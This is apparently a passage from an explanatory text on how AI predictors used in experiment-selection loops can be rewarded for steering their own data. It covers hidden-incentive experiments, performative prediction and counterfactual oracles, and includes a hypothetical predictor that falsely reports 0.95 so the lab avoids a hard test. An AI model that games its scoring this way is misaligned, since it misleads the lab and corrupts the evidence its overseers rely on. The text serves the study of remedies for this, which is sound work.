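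*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if the decision maker chooses an option on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one, the predictors' only best policy is to be honest about every option. The decision maker never has to randomize. But slight errors in the forecasts are enough to make the predictors disagree on every option, and the choice then has nothing to do with what the decision maker wants.

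That drawback is less serious for experiments than for business decisions. A lab often wants to run the experiment for which its two predictors give different forecasts, because the result will show which is right. But if both predictors learned from the same data, much of their disagreement would come from training errors rather than open scientific questions.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

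In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning programs exploit chances to change their own future data. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner wouldn't learn to act on it no matter how long it trained, and *revealed* if it would. They worried that a small change to the training method could reveal an incentive without changing the stated objective.

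In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the right prediction is zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but removes all the randomness from one of the next two numbers.

Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusted each prediction only to reduce the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. It regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent, then makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often came to make the false prediction. The error measure had not changed, but the copying step favoured learners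 that had made their own next target easy to predict.

The second test is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Here the program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point from the next round's. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation would show that it had learned to give up reward now for more later. Again, learners passed under ordinary training and often failed under population-based training. Failures were more common with larger populations, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and with shorter intervals between rounds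 of copying.

Copying the best learners can create the incentive, and so can using a reinforcement-learning program to tune the learner to maximize its total reward over several steps. Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed even without an outer process. It estimates the value of each move by averaging the rewards that followed it. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for −0.5, so cooperation looks at least as good as defection. In 10 of 30 trials the learner settled on cooperating most of the time, but only from a starting point the researchers had chosen to encourage cooperation. Without that starting point it always defected.

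The Q-learning failure is directly relevant to a predictor that learns from its own past answers. The Q-learner uses its current move as evidence about its previous one, and credits the current move with a reward that the previous one earned. The do(·) questions are meant to prevent this error, because an answer set from outside is not evidence about the past.

The last experiment simulates a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page makes readers more interested in its topic, and readers who like what they see visit more often. A small neural network learns to predict which article each reader will choose. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without copying the most accurate learners every ten steps.

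Copying made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the readers' interests change faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra drift appeared only among learners more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, copying was associated with less drift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. They built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selecting for accuracy can increase drift, but not how common drift is on real sites.

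The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit of its actions goes to another learner. It brought results on both simple tests close to those of ordinary training, although 10 learners with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It eliminated the Q-learning failures but made no significant difference to the drift on the news site.

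Swapping wouldn't solve the problem of runs A and B either, because a predictor that avoids a difficult test benefits in the same round, before anyone can move it to another lab. Swapping removes only the benefits that arrive later, such as those from steering a research programme towards questions with predictable answers.

### What passes from one predictor to the next

A series of training runs can favour steering only if some trait varies between predictors, passes to their successors, and survives because of results that the predictors influenced. A lab can prevent this at several points.

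If every training run starts from a new random network, only the data pass to the next predictor. A predictor that caused the lab to do easy experiments has only helped a later predictor, and no training signal rewards it for that. But starting again after every experiment would take a lot of compute, and a lab that does one run a day would rather continue training yesterday's network. Continuing by plain fitting doesn't introduce a comparison between predictors. The risk of rewarding predictors for causing easy experiments rises when the lab maintains several lines of predictors and keeps the most accurate.

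Suppose ten laboratories each have their own predictor. Nine of the predictors are honest, and their laboratories do run A every day. The tenth reports 0.95 for run A, so its laboratory does run B. If head office compares each predictor's accuracy in its own laboratory, the dishonest one scores better by 0.09 to 0.25. Head office then installs it everywhere, and none of the laboratories does run A anymore.

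Suppose that head office pools the results and scores every predictor on all of them. Nine-tenths of the results come from run A. The honest predictors have an average loss of 0.23 and the dishonest one has 0.42, so the ranking reverses without any randizing. If all ten predictors had made the same false claim, though, nobody would have done run A, and there would be no results to show that the claim was false.

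This case shows how a lab could defeat the purpose of the 2026 rules while appearing to comply. The rules allow comparisons on fixed data, and each lab's dataset is fixed by the end of the year. But each predictor helped choose its own dataset, so comparing their scores rewards them for the consequences of their answers. The rules work as intended only if every predictor is scored on the same data and none influenced those data more than the others.

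Developers can also link one run to the next. If they keep whichever network design has the best record in live use, they are selecting designs partly for the data that earlier predictors caused the lab to collect. Choosing among a few designs once a year is much weaker selection than copying the best of a thousand learners every few steps, but it works in the same direction.

### Forecasts that change the result

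An answer can influence how an experiment turns out, as well as which experiment happens. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that three scholars later replied that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes.

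In the earlier example, the catalyst had a 0.6 chance of lasting the week if the technicians heard 0.9, and a 0.8 chance if they heard 0.3. If the response is a straight line between and beyond those points, the chance after a forecast $q$ is

$$r(q)=0.9-\tfrac{q}{3}.$$

Suppose the lab announces 0.9, observes many weeks, and retrains. The new predictor predicts 0.6, because the catalyst lasted that often. The technicians become more careful, so the next predictor predicts 0.7, and later ones predict 0.667 and 0.678. The series settles at 0.675, the only forecast that is still accurate after the lab announces it. Each predictor fitted the latest data, and no training signal rewarded any of them for changing the technicians' behaviour.

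*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such loops, describes two alternating steps: developers optimize a model, and its release then changes the data. According to the survey, researchers look for methods of producing models that do well on the data those models bring about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a model's error on that data *performative risk*.

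A lab that trained its predictor to minimize this risk would be rewarding it for steering. In the catalyst example, the forecast with the lowest average loss is 0.64 rather than 0.675. This forecast is slightly too low, because the catalyst then has a 0.687 chance of lasting. But it also makes the technicians a little more careful, so the result is easier to predict, and this lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. The advantage here is only 0.002, but it can be much larger when forecasts fulfil themselves. Suppose forecasts of 98 per cent and 10 per cent would both come true in the palladium example. Their average losses are 0.02 and 0.09, so a predictor selected for live accuracy would announce the shortage.

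Sometimes no forecast is accurate once people act on it. Suppose a hot run normally has a 20 per cent chance of fire, but only a 2 per cent chance if the technicians take precautions, which they do whenever the forecast is at least 10 per cent. A forecast of 20 per cent prompts precautions that cut the risk to 2 per cent, but if the next forecast is 2 per cent, the technicians take no precautions and the risk returns to 20 per cent. If each new predictor learns only the latest fire rate, the forecasts alternate between these two figures. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold release the forecast closest to the resulting risk. Here that is 10 per cent, which prompts the precautions and so overstates the risk by eight percentage points.

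Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible in a statistical sense, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but adds that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. In the hot run, for example, a forecaster could announce almost exactly 10 per cent every day, randomly picking a number just above the technicians' threshold five times in nine and just below it the other four. Fires would then follow 10 per cent of the forecasts, as announced, but would be five times as common as if the technicians always took precautions.

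The lab can often avoid the problem by asking for the chance of fire with precautions and the chance without them, since no announcement changes either one. But a predictor can learn them separately only if the records show which runs had precautions. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical case in which asthma patients with pneumonia appeared to be at lower risk than other patients because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the apparent risk and treated them less would have put them in danger. A lab's hot runs could look safe for the same reason if technicians had spent years taking precautions in response to earlier predictions.

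### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the *counterfactual oracle* as a way to remove the reward for influence altogether. Every so often, a random device hides the system's answer so that nobody reads it, and the system is scored only on those answers. Since a hidden answer can't affect what people do, the best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

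This works well for a question such as next year's rainfall, where people can carry on as normal while the answer stays hidden. In an experiment loop, the selector needs the predictor's answers to choose an experiment, so when they are hidden the lab has to choose another way, such as by drawing lots. In the example of runs A and B, tossing a coin in these blind rounds gives an honest predictor an average loss of 0.17 and the dishonest one 0.27. As before, the honest predictor does better because the forecasts no longer determine which of them the lab tests.

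The main drawback of blind rounds is lost experiments. If one round in 20 is blind and the list has 20 entries, each entry comes up in a blind round once every 400 rounds on average. At one experiment a day, the lab would wait more than a year on average to score a given forecast, and it would give up 5 per cent of its rounds to experiments picked at random. It could still add results from all the other rounds to the training data, because plain fitting to them doesn't reward influence. The lab needs blind rounds only to compare predictors, so it would lose fewer experiments if it did this rarely.

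A counterfactual oracle's answers also leave out how people react to them, because they describe what would happen if nobody read them. If the technicians take precautions only after a warning, the oracle would report a 20 per cent chance of fire for the hot run, which is the chance without precautions. That figure is useful as a warning, but it is wrong for deciding whether to go ahead once the technicians have taken precautions. The do(·) questions avoid this problem if the predictor can answer them accurately.

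The blind rounds also create a safety problem. The harm check depends on the predictor's estimates, and if the lab reads those estimates, the round is no longer blind. The lab could choose at random only from experiments that the chemist has approved in advance, but then it would never score the predictor on unfamiliar experiments, where the selector relies on it most. The lab could instead use an older predictor that isn't part of the comparison for the harm check. The new predictor would then have no influence over which experiments pass, but the lab would be trusting the older one's estimates for experiments new to both.
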